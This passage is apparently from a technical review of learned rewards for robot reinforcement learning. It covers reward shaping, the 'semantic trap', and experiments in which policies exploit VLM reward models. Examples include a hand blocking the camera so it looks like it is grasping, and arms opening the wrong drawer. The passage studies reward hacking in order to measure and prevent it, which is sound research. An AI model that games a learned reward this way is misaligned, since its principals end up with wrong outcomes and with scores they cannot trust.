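| Always negative | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Learned for the absorbing state | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The absorbing-state method opened the red door about as often as an agent choosing at random. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the original might have done better. Still, their explanation is convincing. Once most of the reward comes from having ended the episode, opening the wrong door earns nearly as much as opening the right one.

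The last row is their own proposal, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the demonstrator's and negative for others. In the idealized case, each wrong action now gives a reward of −R, so the alternating policy has a negative return while finishing earns R. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that, early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the untrained policy, so most rewards under this formula are negative and the policy may learn to end the episode.

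Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found that agents trained with the always-positive reward reached at least 91% of the expert's score on all six simulated control tasks tested. Agents trained with the mixed-sign reward scored close to zero on three of them, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. In these three tasks, a walking or hopping robot's episode ends early if it loses a healthy posture, so a built-in bonus for continuing suits them. The same bonus is unsuitable for a robot that should open a drawer and stop, because it rewards the robot for continuing.

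### The semantic trap

One way to avoid rewarding a robot for waiting is to reward only the change in progress at each step, rather than the progress itself. A robot that holds the drawer at 0.9 then earns nothing for holding it there. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares rewarding a score with rewarding its improvement in robot locomotion.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward equal to the change in progress still encourages stalling, a problem they call the semantic trap. Their VLM compares camera images from before and after a movement, using images of the start and the finished task as references. They trained it on about 3,400 hours of robot and human video. Annotators divided demonstrations into subtasks, and progress labels rise in equal steps through each subtask, so the labels still depend on position in a successful execution.

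The model outputs each gain in progress as a percentage of the distance remaining, and each loss as a percentage of the distance already covered. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as +50%, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −50%. This keeps the running estimate between 0 and 1 however many changes the program adds up. To limit accumulated errors, the program averages the running estimate with two others, one from comparing the current images with the start and one from comparing them with the goal.

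Write Φ(s) for the estimated progress in state s. If the reward is Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), each intermediate value counts twice, once as a gain when the robot arrives and once as a subtraction one step later. The subtraction is slightly smaller because of discounting. Over T steps the return is therefore

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(sₜ₋₁ at t = T)] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s at step T)

Tan and colleagues let T go to infinity, which makes the last term vanish and leaves a weighted sum of the progress values along the way. They conclude that a robot earns the most reward by quickly reaching a high-progress state and staying there instead of completing the task.

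That conclusion doesn't hold for a robot that can finish safely. The last term vanishes only if the episode never ends. When an episode ends in success, that term has the combined weight of all the steps that would have followed, so finishing counts the same as staying at progress 1.0 forever. From progress 0.9, finishing on the next step earns 0.1 and waiting earns 0.

The trap appears when the last step is risky. Suppose the gripper may slip during the final pull, letting the drawer slide back from 0.9 to 0.2. If the pull succeeds with probability p, and the robot gets only one attempt, trying pays when

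0.1p − 0.7(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%

A robot with an 80% chance of success would earn an average of −0.06 by trying and 0 by waiting. Every progress estimate in this example is correct, yet the reward ranks a policy that opens the drawer four times out of five below one that never opens it. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this kind of reversal makes a pair of rewards hackable.

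A completion bonus of 1 changes the condition to

1.1p − 0.7(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.7/1.8 ≈ 39%

A bonus of 10 lowers the threshold to about 6.5%. This problem is much milder than the one caused by rewarding progress at every step, where a bonus of 10 made no difference.

The chance to try again also helps. If the robot earns back the lost 0.7 thirty steps after a slip, the slip reduces its return only through discounting, and the threshold without any bonus drops from 87.5% to about 65%. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a person moved the target board while a robot was inserting a block, the robot missed, and the progress estimate fell sharply. The robot then realigned the block and completed the insertion. A robot cannot recover this way after spilling its cargo or breaking a glass.

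Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar effect of risk for a simulated cyclist rewarded for balancing and for reaching a distant goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, riding in circles may be the best policy under the combined reward.

### Potential-based shaping

The correction that Tan and colleagues adopt is much older than their system. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to make learning faster. They proved that a particular kind of addition leaves the best policy unchanged. It uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and pays

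F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the robot moves from s to s′. With estimated progress as the potential, this differs from the plain change in progress only by the factor γ on the new value. That factor makes the intermediate terms cancel exactly when the discounted rewards are added up:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and the same happens to every later value until the last. After T steps the sum is

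γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the robot started, which the policy doesn't control. The first term disappears in an episode that never ends, provided Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. In an episode that ends, the first term can vary with the outcome. The usual solution is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state, whether the robot succeeded or failed.

If Φ is not set to zero at the end of an episode, the progress model's errors get back into the objective. Suppose the model gives 1.0 to an open middle drawer and 0.8 to an open upper drawer, and both episodes end after 50 steps. The discounted terms left over are about 0.61 and 0.48. They act as a learned outcome reward, which gives the robot a large reward for opening the wrong drawer. Setting Φ to zero at the end removes both terms.

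Shaping then changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the shaped and unshaped rewards rank all policies in the same order. This is one of the two exceptions to the impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper.

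Shaping also removes the penalty for a risky final pull. With a completion bonus of 1 and F in place of the plain change in progress, holding the drawer at 0.9 gives a reward of −0.009 per step, or −0.9 in the limit. A failed pull gives −0.702 immediately and another −0.198 from waiting at 0.2 afterwards, for the same total of −0.9. A successful pull gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Trying is therefore better than waiting by exactly p, the probability of success, and the threshold above which trying is better falls from 39% to zero.

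If the program stops every episode after 100 steps and leaves the final progress estimates in place, a robot that waits keeps part of its 0.9. Trying to finish then has a higher expected reward than waiting only if the chance of success exceeds about 13%.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any change to the reward that is neither potential-based nor a rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In a well-known example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

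Klassen illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step forward adds 3. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1, so without discounting the rider can collect more than any finite goal reward by going back and forth for long enough. If the extra reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back also subtracts 3, and the round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

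The drawback of setting the potential to zero at the end is that a rollout that reached 0.9 and ran out of time loses everything it gained, so it finishes with the same total as a rollout in which the robot never moved. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) faced a similar choice in *ELLA*, which adds bonuses for subtasks in simulated grid worlds. They subtracted the earlier bonuses at the end of successful rollouts, so that a success earned exactly what it would have earned without the bonuses. Subtracting them after failures too would also have preserved the best policy, but they expected it to remove much of the help with learning.

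One safeguard is to limit the size of the bonuses for completing subtasks. The agent can collect each of n bonuses only once per episode, and each must be smaller than γᴴr/n, where γ is the discount factor, H is the maximum number of steps and r is the reward for succeeding at the last step. With γ = 0.99, four subtasks, a limit of 100 steps and a success reward of 1, each bonus has to stay below about 0.09. Learned classifiers decide when the agent has completed a subtask, and they can be wrong, but even an agent wrongly given all four bonuses would earn less than one that completed the whole task.

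### Why shaping needs a completion reward

If the engineer removes the completion reward and keeps only the shaping reward F, with the potential set to zero at the end, every policy from a given starting state has the same return, −Φ(s₀). Opening the middle drawer, opening the upper drawer and staying still are then equally good, so the completion reward has to define the objective.

Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the future return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that shaping leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at values based on the potential and then training on the original reward. Shaping with a progress model therefore has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates, which helps it learn faster if the model is good but misleads it at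 first if the model is poor.

This limits the damage from a model that scores the wrong drawer too highly. Its scores may lead the robot to that drawer early in training, but they can't make opening it the best policy. The guarantee doesn't cover how long the robot takes to learn not to open it, so an engineer who stops training too soon may still get a policy that opens the wrong drawer.

Robo-Dopamine adds a completion reward of 1 to the shaping reward. Tan and colleagues give the completion reward when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95, so that a person doesn't have to watch every attempt, but this means a false positive also receives the full reward. They also describe an optional check that gives new estimates less weight when those based on the start image and the goal image disagree, which they expect to happen in unfamiliar situations. The check can't detect an error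 that both estimates share.

Tan and colleagues tested their shaping method on three real-robot tasks. The full system succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on average, compared with 41.3% without shaping. They report that the robots without shaping reached states that were good enough and then stalled, as we would expect from the example with the risky pull. But they don't state whether the version without shaping kept the completion reward. If it didn't, some of the 43.7-point drop may come from losing that reward, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of the factor γ.

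Over ten simulated tasks, Robo-Dopamine and training on a completion reward alone reached almost equal final success rates, at 81.0% and 79.9%. Robo-Dopamine needed 395 rollouts to reach 80% of its final success rate, while the other method needed 560. One would expect faster learning and a similar final result from shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. On eight real-robot tasks, the gap in final success was much larger, at 95.2% against 68.0%. This gap is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that either method will find the best policy in the limited time available on a real robot.

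## Documented cases of robots exploiting learned rewards

When a robot's score under a learned reward rises, the robot may be getting better at its task or exploiting a fault in the reward. Telling which requires training a policy on the reward and then checking the policy's behavior independently of that reward. In an early case, people noticed the fault by watching the robot. Later experiments compared the learned score with simulator state or counted successes on a real robot.

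### Behaviour that looks right from one camera

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects without demonstrations. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the one that came closer to the goal. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train the policy, and the person then compared clips of the new behaviour.

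A reward model trained on demonstrations has few examples of failure to learn from. Training on human comparisons avoids this problem because the clips being compared come from a policy still in training and include plenty of failures. But the method only works if the person comparing the clips can recognize a failure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes a robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

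The person judging the clips saw each one from a single viewpoint and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. Even a reward model that predicted the person's choices perfectly would have reproduced this error. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate. Dharna and colleagues report no scores or count of real grasps, so how far the learned reward differed from the true reward is unknown.

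A student project later found a similar weakness in a VLM. A simulated Fetch robot arm had to bring its gripper to a red target, and the VLM, Gemma-3, computed a reward from a rendered image of each state. Before any training, the students placed the gripper at known positions and compared the reward with the true distance. The correlation between reward and closeness was 0.6 when the gripper and target lay in a plane parallel to the image, but −0.2 when one was behind the other along the camera's line of sight.

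This reward encourages a robot to line up with the target in the image but gives it almost no incentive to correct an error in depth. The students tested the trained policy on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions fell in a narrow corridor along the camera's viewing direction, and only 7% of attempts ended close enough to the target to count as successes.

They then trained again with half of the simulated environments filmed from the front and half from the side. A gripper that looks aligned from the front but is too far forward looks wrong from the side. The success rate rose to 41%, and the depth error largely disappeared. Most attempts still failed, so adding the side view removed one exploit without making the reward accurate. This was a small project with few training runs, but its evidence is unusually strong in one respect, because the students had measured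 the reward's weak direction beforehand and the trained policy erred in that direction.

### Training from scratch with a VLM as the only reward

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. Their reward model, also called SOLE-R1, writes a short explanation of what changed in the video and then estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. They compared it with general-purpose VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and with specialized reward models such as Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND.

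The test covered 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real tabletop robot. Every policy started with random movements and received no demonstrations, true rewards or success labels. Policies trained on SOLE-R1's scores reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. The number was seven with GPT-5 as the judge and five with Gemini.

To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress score the judge gives during a rollout, averaged over rollouts. True success is the same average computed from the simulator's reward. They classified a failure as reward hacking if perceived success was high and true success was low. If both were low, they called the failure signal-limited, meaning the scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

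By this test, the general-purpose VLMs failed mainly through reward hacking, in which policies found behaviours that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. SOLE-R1's failures were more often signal-limited, meaning that its rewards usually reflected the robot's lack of success but didn't give it enough guidance to improve.

This comparison is less conclusive because it uses the highest score in each rollout. Suppose a judge wrongly gives the top score to 2% of frames, at random. In a rollout of 100 frames, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Perceived success would then be high even for a policy that had learned nothing. Comparing perceived success before and after training would help separate this effect from hacking, because random errors would also occur before training.

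When Schroeder and colleagues reviewed the rollouts, they found that judges missed brief events and misread partly visible objects. Judges also gave moderate scores to states that only resembled the goal, such as when the gripper was close to an object or aligned with it. A robot can learn to reach such states reliably and hold them.

Schroeder and colleagues tried potential-based shaping but found it sufficient to reward the plain progress estimate at every step, so a robot may also earn a high reward by holding a position partway through the task. If the judge scores hovering beside the object at 60% of the maximum, a robot that hovers throughout earns 60% of the maximum total reward. That may be more than it would earn by trying to grasp the object and often knocking it away.

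Another experiment links reward hacking to a shortage of failed attempts in the training data. SOLE-R1's training set includes simulated demonstrations that the researchers disrupted with random actions, so the robot goes off course and sometimes recovers. They computed the progress labels from the distances between the gripper, the object and the goal in the simulator. When they trained a version only on expert videos and the reversed clips, reward hacking increased substantially. The model gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal, and policies exploited those scores.

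This result goes further than the offline tests of reward models because it traces the error from the training data into a policy's behaviour. It also suggests that playing successful videos backwards is not enough. Removing the written explanations instead made the progress scores flatter and noisier, and more of the failures were signal-limited.

### Wrong objects and closed drawers on real robots

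Real-robot experiments usually start with a policy that already succeeds some of the time. Lee and colleagues trained a WidowX robot arm to open a drawer and to move a toy monkey onto a towel. They used DSRL, an algorithm that improves a pretrained policy by changing the random noise from which it generates its actions. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, and the robot received a reward only at the end of an attempt. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

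| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a vision-language model whose training included robot data. In one attempt at the drawer task, the gripper missed the handle and dropped to one side. The drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave the same score to an attempt that ended with the monkey held above the towel. It also gave only 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer.

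Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the first video in detail, without naming the task. The model described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. Confirmation bias from the instruction, which Memmel and colleagues blame for such errors, can't explain this one. The model seems to have filled in the usual next step after a gripper approaches a handle.

These errors help explain why the robot learned less from Gemini's scores than from human rewards, but they don't show that it learned to exploit the errors. Its success rate didn't fall below the starting level on either task, and the false negatives also weakened the training signal. The person also gave rewards of 0 or 1, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. The gap between the human judge and RoboReward on the drawer task is two trials out of 20.

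*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RRM-Bench-1K, describes a case in which false positives changed what the robot learned. The researchers also used DSRL, starting from π₀, a pretrained policy that follows written instructions. The reward model supplied the rewards and decided when the robot had succeeded, which ended the attempt. People intervened only to put the objects back.

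π₀ succeeded 20% of the time on a single-stage task before training. After 10,000 steps, or at most 45 minutes, its success rate reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with the smaller version of RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward's false positives. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot did an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early, and training reinforced the mistake.

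Ending the attempt when success is detected makes a false positive more harmful. Suppose the robot can lift the wrong object at step 30 because it is nearer, but needs until step 60 to lift the right one. With a reward of 1 on detection and a discount factor of 0.99, lifting the wrong object gives a discounted reward of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for the right one. The robot also loses the chance to put the wrong object down and lift the right one.

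In a second experiment, the reward model also determined when the robot moved from the first stage of a task to the next. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. A false positive in the first stage is especially damaging because the robot receives the second instruction before it has completed the step that instruction depends on.

This comparison comes from the developers of the winning model. Lee and colleagues built RoboReward to grade finished episodes, but the comparison also used it to decide when an episode was finished. The sample is also small, since the 85% and 55% success rates correspond to 17 and 11 successes in 20 trials each. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The difference on the two-stage task, 14 successes against 4, is much harder to explain by chance.

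Training on RoboReward still more than doubled the single-stage success rate. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, that result could count as reward hacking only if the true reward also penalizes picking up the wrong object.

Robometer itself did far worse in the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues, where specialized reward models had near-zero success on almost all tasks, apart from a few in Meta-World. The two papers used different tasks and algorithms, and they also started from very different policies. π₀ already moves towards objects and grasps them, so most of its rollouts look somewhat like the videos that reward models train on, whereas a robot moving at random produces states unlike anything in those videos. A reward model that works well for improving a competent policy may therefore be useless or exploitable when training one from scratch.

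### Refitting the reward to the policy's own behaviour

If training leads a policy into states that the reward model scores inaccurately, researchers can collect those states and keep training the reward model on them. *PROGRESSOR*, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, does this with a model that compares the current image with images of the start and the goal, then outputs a progress estimate μ and the uncertainty of that estimate. The reward is μ minus a penalty for uncertainty.

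The model first learns frame-order labels from expert videos. Once the robot starts practising, a second update, called push-back, lowers the scores of the robot's own rollouts by setting the target for each image to 0.9 times its current score. The model also continues training on expert videos, which keeps all the scores from sinking to zero.

A simplified calculation shows what push-back does to an image of a finished task. Let w be the share of the training examples of this image that come from expert videos, where the target is 1. The remaining examples come from the robot. If the model can score this image independently of others, repeated updates settle where its score equals the average target:

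μ = w + (1 − w) × 0.9μ, so μ = w / (0.1 + 0.9w)

The expert videos never show the wrong drawer open, so w is 0 for that image and its score sinks towards zero, falling from 0.8 to below 0.4 after seven rounds. The score for an image of the right drawer open settles at 0.91 if the image appears equally often in the expert's and the robot's examples. If the robot supplies nine out of ten examples, that score falls to 0.53.

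Suppose the robot opens the right drawer in a way that no demonstrator used, perhaps by hooking a finger over its top edge. The expert videos don't contain an image of that success either, so w is again 0 and the image's score falls, just as the wrong drawer's did. In a real network, similar images affect each other's scores, which may keep some unusual successes from scoring low. But the push-back target depends only on who produced the image, not on whether the task is complete.

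Ayalew and colleagues trained policies on six Meta-World tasks. Push-back helped considerably, particularly with opening a door and using a hammer. On the point-reaching task, however, the return peaked within the first tenth of training and then declined, though less so without push-back. They suspect that the updates had begun to penalize the robot too heavily even when its behaviour closely resembled the expert's.

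The same problem is worse in adversarial imitation, because the discriminator's target for the policy's behaviour is 0 instead of 0.9μ. In the calculation above, the score would settle at w, so even a perfect result would score only 0.5 if it appeared equally often in both sources.

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in a simulated grid world. An agent moved coloured blocks to satisfy instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. A discriminator trained on correct arrangements as positives and states the agent had visited as negatives. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever the discriminator scored the current state above 0.5.

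As the agent improves, more of the negatives are correct arrangements. Suppose four arrangements satisfy an instruction and appear equally often among the positives. An agent that has learned to build one of them might spend 80% of its time in that state. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an ideal discriminator then gives that arrangement a score of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.80), or about 0.24, so the agent's reward drops to zero even though it has solved the task.

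As a remedy, Bahdanau and colleagues propose ranking the visited states by the discriminator's score and discarding the highest-ranked ones before using the rest as negatives. Discarding the top 75% worked best, with a success rate of 99.5%. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

Discarding three quarters of the data fits this task because episodes lasted 30 steps, so an agent that finished after seven steps and stayed put would spend 77% of its time in a correct state. If a robot completed its task only at the end of an attempt, much less of the data would need to be discarded.

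Discarding the highest-ranked states also discards the failures that the reward overrates most. If a state with the wrong drawer open scores almost as high as one with the right drawer open, the rule discards both, and the discriminator never learns that the first is a failure. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too much may remove the most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning the share discarded for each task. They could check each setting against a programmed test of success, but an engineer who is learning a reward because no such test exists would have nothing reliable to tune against.

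Some false positives may be useful early in training. The agent learned its block-moving tasks more easily from the learned reward than from the true reward, using the same basic algorithm. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was easy to earn at first and became stricter as the discriminator improved, giving the agent gradually harder goals. That benefit depends on the discriminator correcting its errors before the agent learns to exploit them.

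### Separating successes from failures

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much wrongly labeled successes harm training. They trained agents in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow key". Agents trained with ordinary adversarial imitation solved none of the four levels tested.

They then used the environment's true success signal to remove successful rollouts from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent's reward still came only from the discriminator's scores. This change alone significantly improved performance and cut the data needed by at least a factor of ten.

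Their explanation also accounts for rewards that respond to irrelevant features. Early in training, only the expert succeeds, so the discriminator can tell the expert's data from the agent's by checking whether the task is done. Once the agent succeeds too, the discriminator has to find other differences, and it may pick up on habits of the expert that have nothing to do with the task. On a real robot, it could use the lighting in the recorded demonstrations.

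Żołna and colleagues mention two remedies from 2019 that don't require a true success signal. Żołna and other colleagues ended episodes that were going well, so that fewer successful states reached the discriminator. Xu and Denil used positive-unlabeled learning, which treats the demonstrations as known successes and the policy's rollouts as a mix of successes and failures in unknown proportions.

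The idea behind positive-unlabeled learning is to subtract the effect of the successes without identifying them. Suppose a share η of the rollouts are successes. The discriminator's average loss for labeling every rollout a failure is

L(rollouts) = η L(successes) + (1 − η) L(failures)

The learner can estimate L(successes) from the demonstrations, solve for L(failures), and train on that. The method needs a value for η, which changes as the robot improves. It also assumes that the robot's successes look like the demonstrator's, so the drawer opened by its top edge remains a problem.

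The 2020 method by Żołna and colleagues pairs expert videos with the wrong instructions, much as ReWiND and RoboReward do, to create negative examples with little risk of labeling a success as a failure. But the discriminator then no longer trains on the agent's own attempts at the given instruction, so the agent may find errors in its scores. The researchers therefore trained a second discriminator to provide an additional reward. One version of it compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's while ignoring the instruction, which brings back some false negatives. With the full method, agents approached a 100% success rate.

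Both this experiment and the block experiment used small grid worlds. Camera images give a discriminator many more incidental differences to use, so the effect could well be larger on a robot, but neither experiment tested that.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

None of these reports shows how often training on a learned reward leads to hacking. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because the behaviour was surprising, and nobody counted the uneventful training runs. Researchers who introduce a new reward model also have a reason to present cases where older models fail.

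Other biases lead to undercounting instead. People can report an exploit only if they notice it, and an automated system that uses its reward model to detect success will record false positives as successes. The grasping hand was relatively easy to catch because anyone who saw it from another angle could see that it was empty. A robot that gently puts the right object in the wrong basket could go unnoticed for much longer.

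The 40-task comparison comes closest to providing a rate of reward hacking, since it tested every judge on the same tasks. Policies trained on GPT-5's scores fell short of 50% success on 33 of them. But that count includes runs in which the policy simply failed to learn, and the number of hacking cases depends on how high perceived success has to be for a failure to count as hacking. The results also apply to policies that start from random movements, not to pretrained ones.

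To estimate how often reward hacking occurs, researchers would have to choose the tasks, reward models and starting policies in advance, repeat each training run several times and measure completion independently. They would also need many runs to rule out a fairly common problem. If 20 independent runs showed no hacking, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

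## Training the same robot on a learned reward and on task completion

To measure how much harm a learned reward does, researchers need to compare it with a correct reward under the same training. *CriticHack*, which Luo and colleagues released in October 2026, does this with copies of one robot policy. They trained every copy with the same algorithm and amount of practice, and changed only the reward. Some copies received scores from a learned reward model, while others received the simulator's own measurement of the task.

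The paper is a preprint from a single group, and nobody appears to have replicated it independently. Still, unlike most of the earlier cases, it repeats each training run several times and measures outcomes separately from the reward.

### The drawer experiment

The main task is to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet. The upper drawer starts partly open, as a distractor. After each attempt, a program reads the drawer positions from the simulator and records one of three outcomes:

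- a success, if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open
- a wrong-object failure, if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm beyond its starting position
- another failure, in most cases an attempt that made little progress

The robot runs a diffusion policy, a network that turns random numbers into a short sequence of arm movements by removing noise in steps. Luo and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate demonstrations, without a learned reward. This initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

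They then fine-tuned the denoising network's 252 million parameters with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, 5,040 in total. They did five runs with each of the two main rewards and tested every final policy on the same 512 random seeds, so that they all faced the same simulated conditions.

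The learned reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame, given eight frames of each attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The control reward was the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. A drawer left 27 mm open earned 0.5, so this reward gave partial credit as well as detecting completion. Each reward came once, at the end of a fixed-length attempt, so the robot couldn't collect more by waiting.

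These are the changes from the initial policy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last two rows are variations on the learned reward.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Measured completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 (+3.8/−3.6) |
| Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |

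Training on Robometer's scores raised the robot's success rate to about 27%, but also raised wrong-object failures to 25%. Training on measured completion raised the success rate to about 31%, and the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the first five runs with each reward, every Robometer run increased wrong-object failures by more than any completion run did. Only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five separate them this completely, so the probability of this result would be .008 if the reward made no difference, which is the p-value the paper reports. After three more runs per reward on a second machine, every Robometer run still showed a larger increase than any completion run. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-object failures than measured completion.

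The success rate doesn't reflect some of the unwanted behavior, because an attempt in which the robot opens both drawers counts as a success. Across the eight Robometer runs, the robot also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open in about half of the added successes. The rate of successes that left the upper drawer roughly in place rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points when the robot was trained on measured completion.

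Whether training on Robometer improved the robot depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success is worth 1 and a wrong-object failure carries a penalty of c, the average gain in the five original runs is 0.102 − 0.109c, which becomes negative once c exceeds about 0.94. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good (c = 1), the average gain is about zero. With any higher penalty, training on Robometer would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. When the robot is trained on measured completion instead, the average gain reaches zero at a penalty close to 9.

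The difference between the two rewards stays between about 8 and 11 points for thresholds from 5 to 50 mm, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 20 mm.

### Other rewards, another starting policy and a real cabinet

RoboReward-8B produced a similar increase in wrong-object failures, so the problem isn't unique to Robometer. But the two models aren't fully independent. According to Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, both start from versions of the same VLM, Qwen3-VL, and their training data overlap.

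Robometer also uses a different reward in its own robot training. At each step, the robot receives −1 plus the model's progress estimate, which lies between 0 and 1. The attempt ends when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6.

Luo and colleagues applied that success test to 4,464 drawer attempts from a related experiment. It fired on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. When it fired, the average step was 236 of 300 for the wrong drawer and 295 for the right one. If the progress estimate were 0.5 during those 59 steps, stopping early would save the robot a penalty of about 30. Early stopping should reward finishing quickly, but here it favours opening the wrong drawer.

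In the three runs trained on this recipe, the simulator ran each attempt for its full length and applied the early stop only when computing the reward. Even so, wrong-object failures rose 9.2 ± 3.6 points more than in the eight runs trained on task completion.

Another set of runs used a second drawer layout and a policy that had already trained against both reward models. This warm-start policy began with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. The control, which rewarded each increase in the middle drawer's opening, raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 5.3 ± 2.8 points, smaller than in the earlier runs, possibly because the policy's earlier training had already pushed it towards the wrong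 drawer.

Each test seed recreates the same conditions before and after training, so the researchers could also see which attempts changed. Over five Robometer runs from the warm start, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes and 189 to wrong-object failures. Another 45 attempts changed in one direction between success and wrong-object failure, and 50 changed in the other. Training mostly taught the robot to open some drawer where it had previously opened none.

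Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3, a real robot arm, at a cabinet built to match the simulated one at full scale. They tested the initial policy and three policies from each kind of training, mixing the conditions in random order. Each condition had 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
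| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on measured completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each policy trained on Robometer's reward opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each policy trained on task completion. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two groups is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. These trials show that the tendency to open the wrong drawer transfers from simulation to a real robot. No policy was trained on the real robot, so the trials can't show whether training there on Robometer's reward would create the same tendency.

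### Why accuracy checks miss the wrong drawer

Engineers commonly test a reward model by checking whether it scores successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was .850, but it was .539 when the only failures included were wrong-object failures, close to the .5 that random scores would give.

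The overall figure is a weighted average, and wrong-object failures have little weight in it. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in other ways. Robometer separated successes from the second group well, with an AUROC of .914:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850

Robometer's overall AUROC would still have been about .76 if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, and only about .93 if it had ranked every such failure below every success. An engineer looking at the overall score could easily miss the difference.

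Across 20,992 attempts by the initial and trained policies in the warm-start experiment, Robometer scored a success above a wrong-object failure only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. The overall AUROC was still .813. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring attempts opened the wrong drawer.

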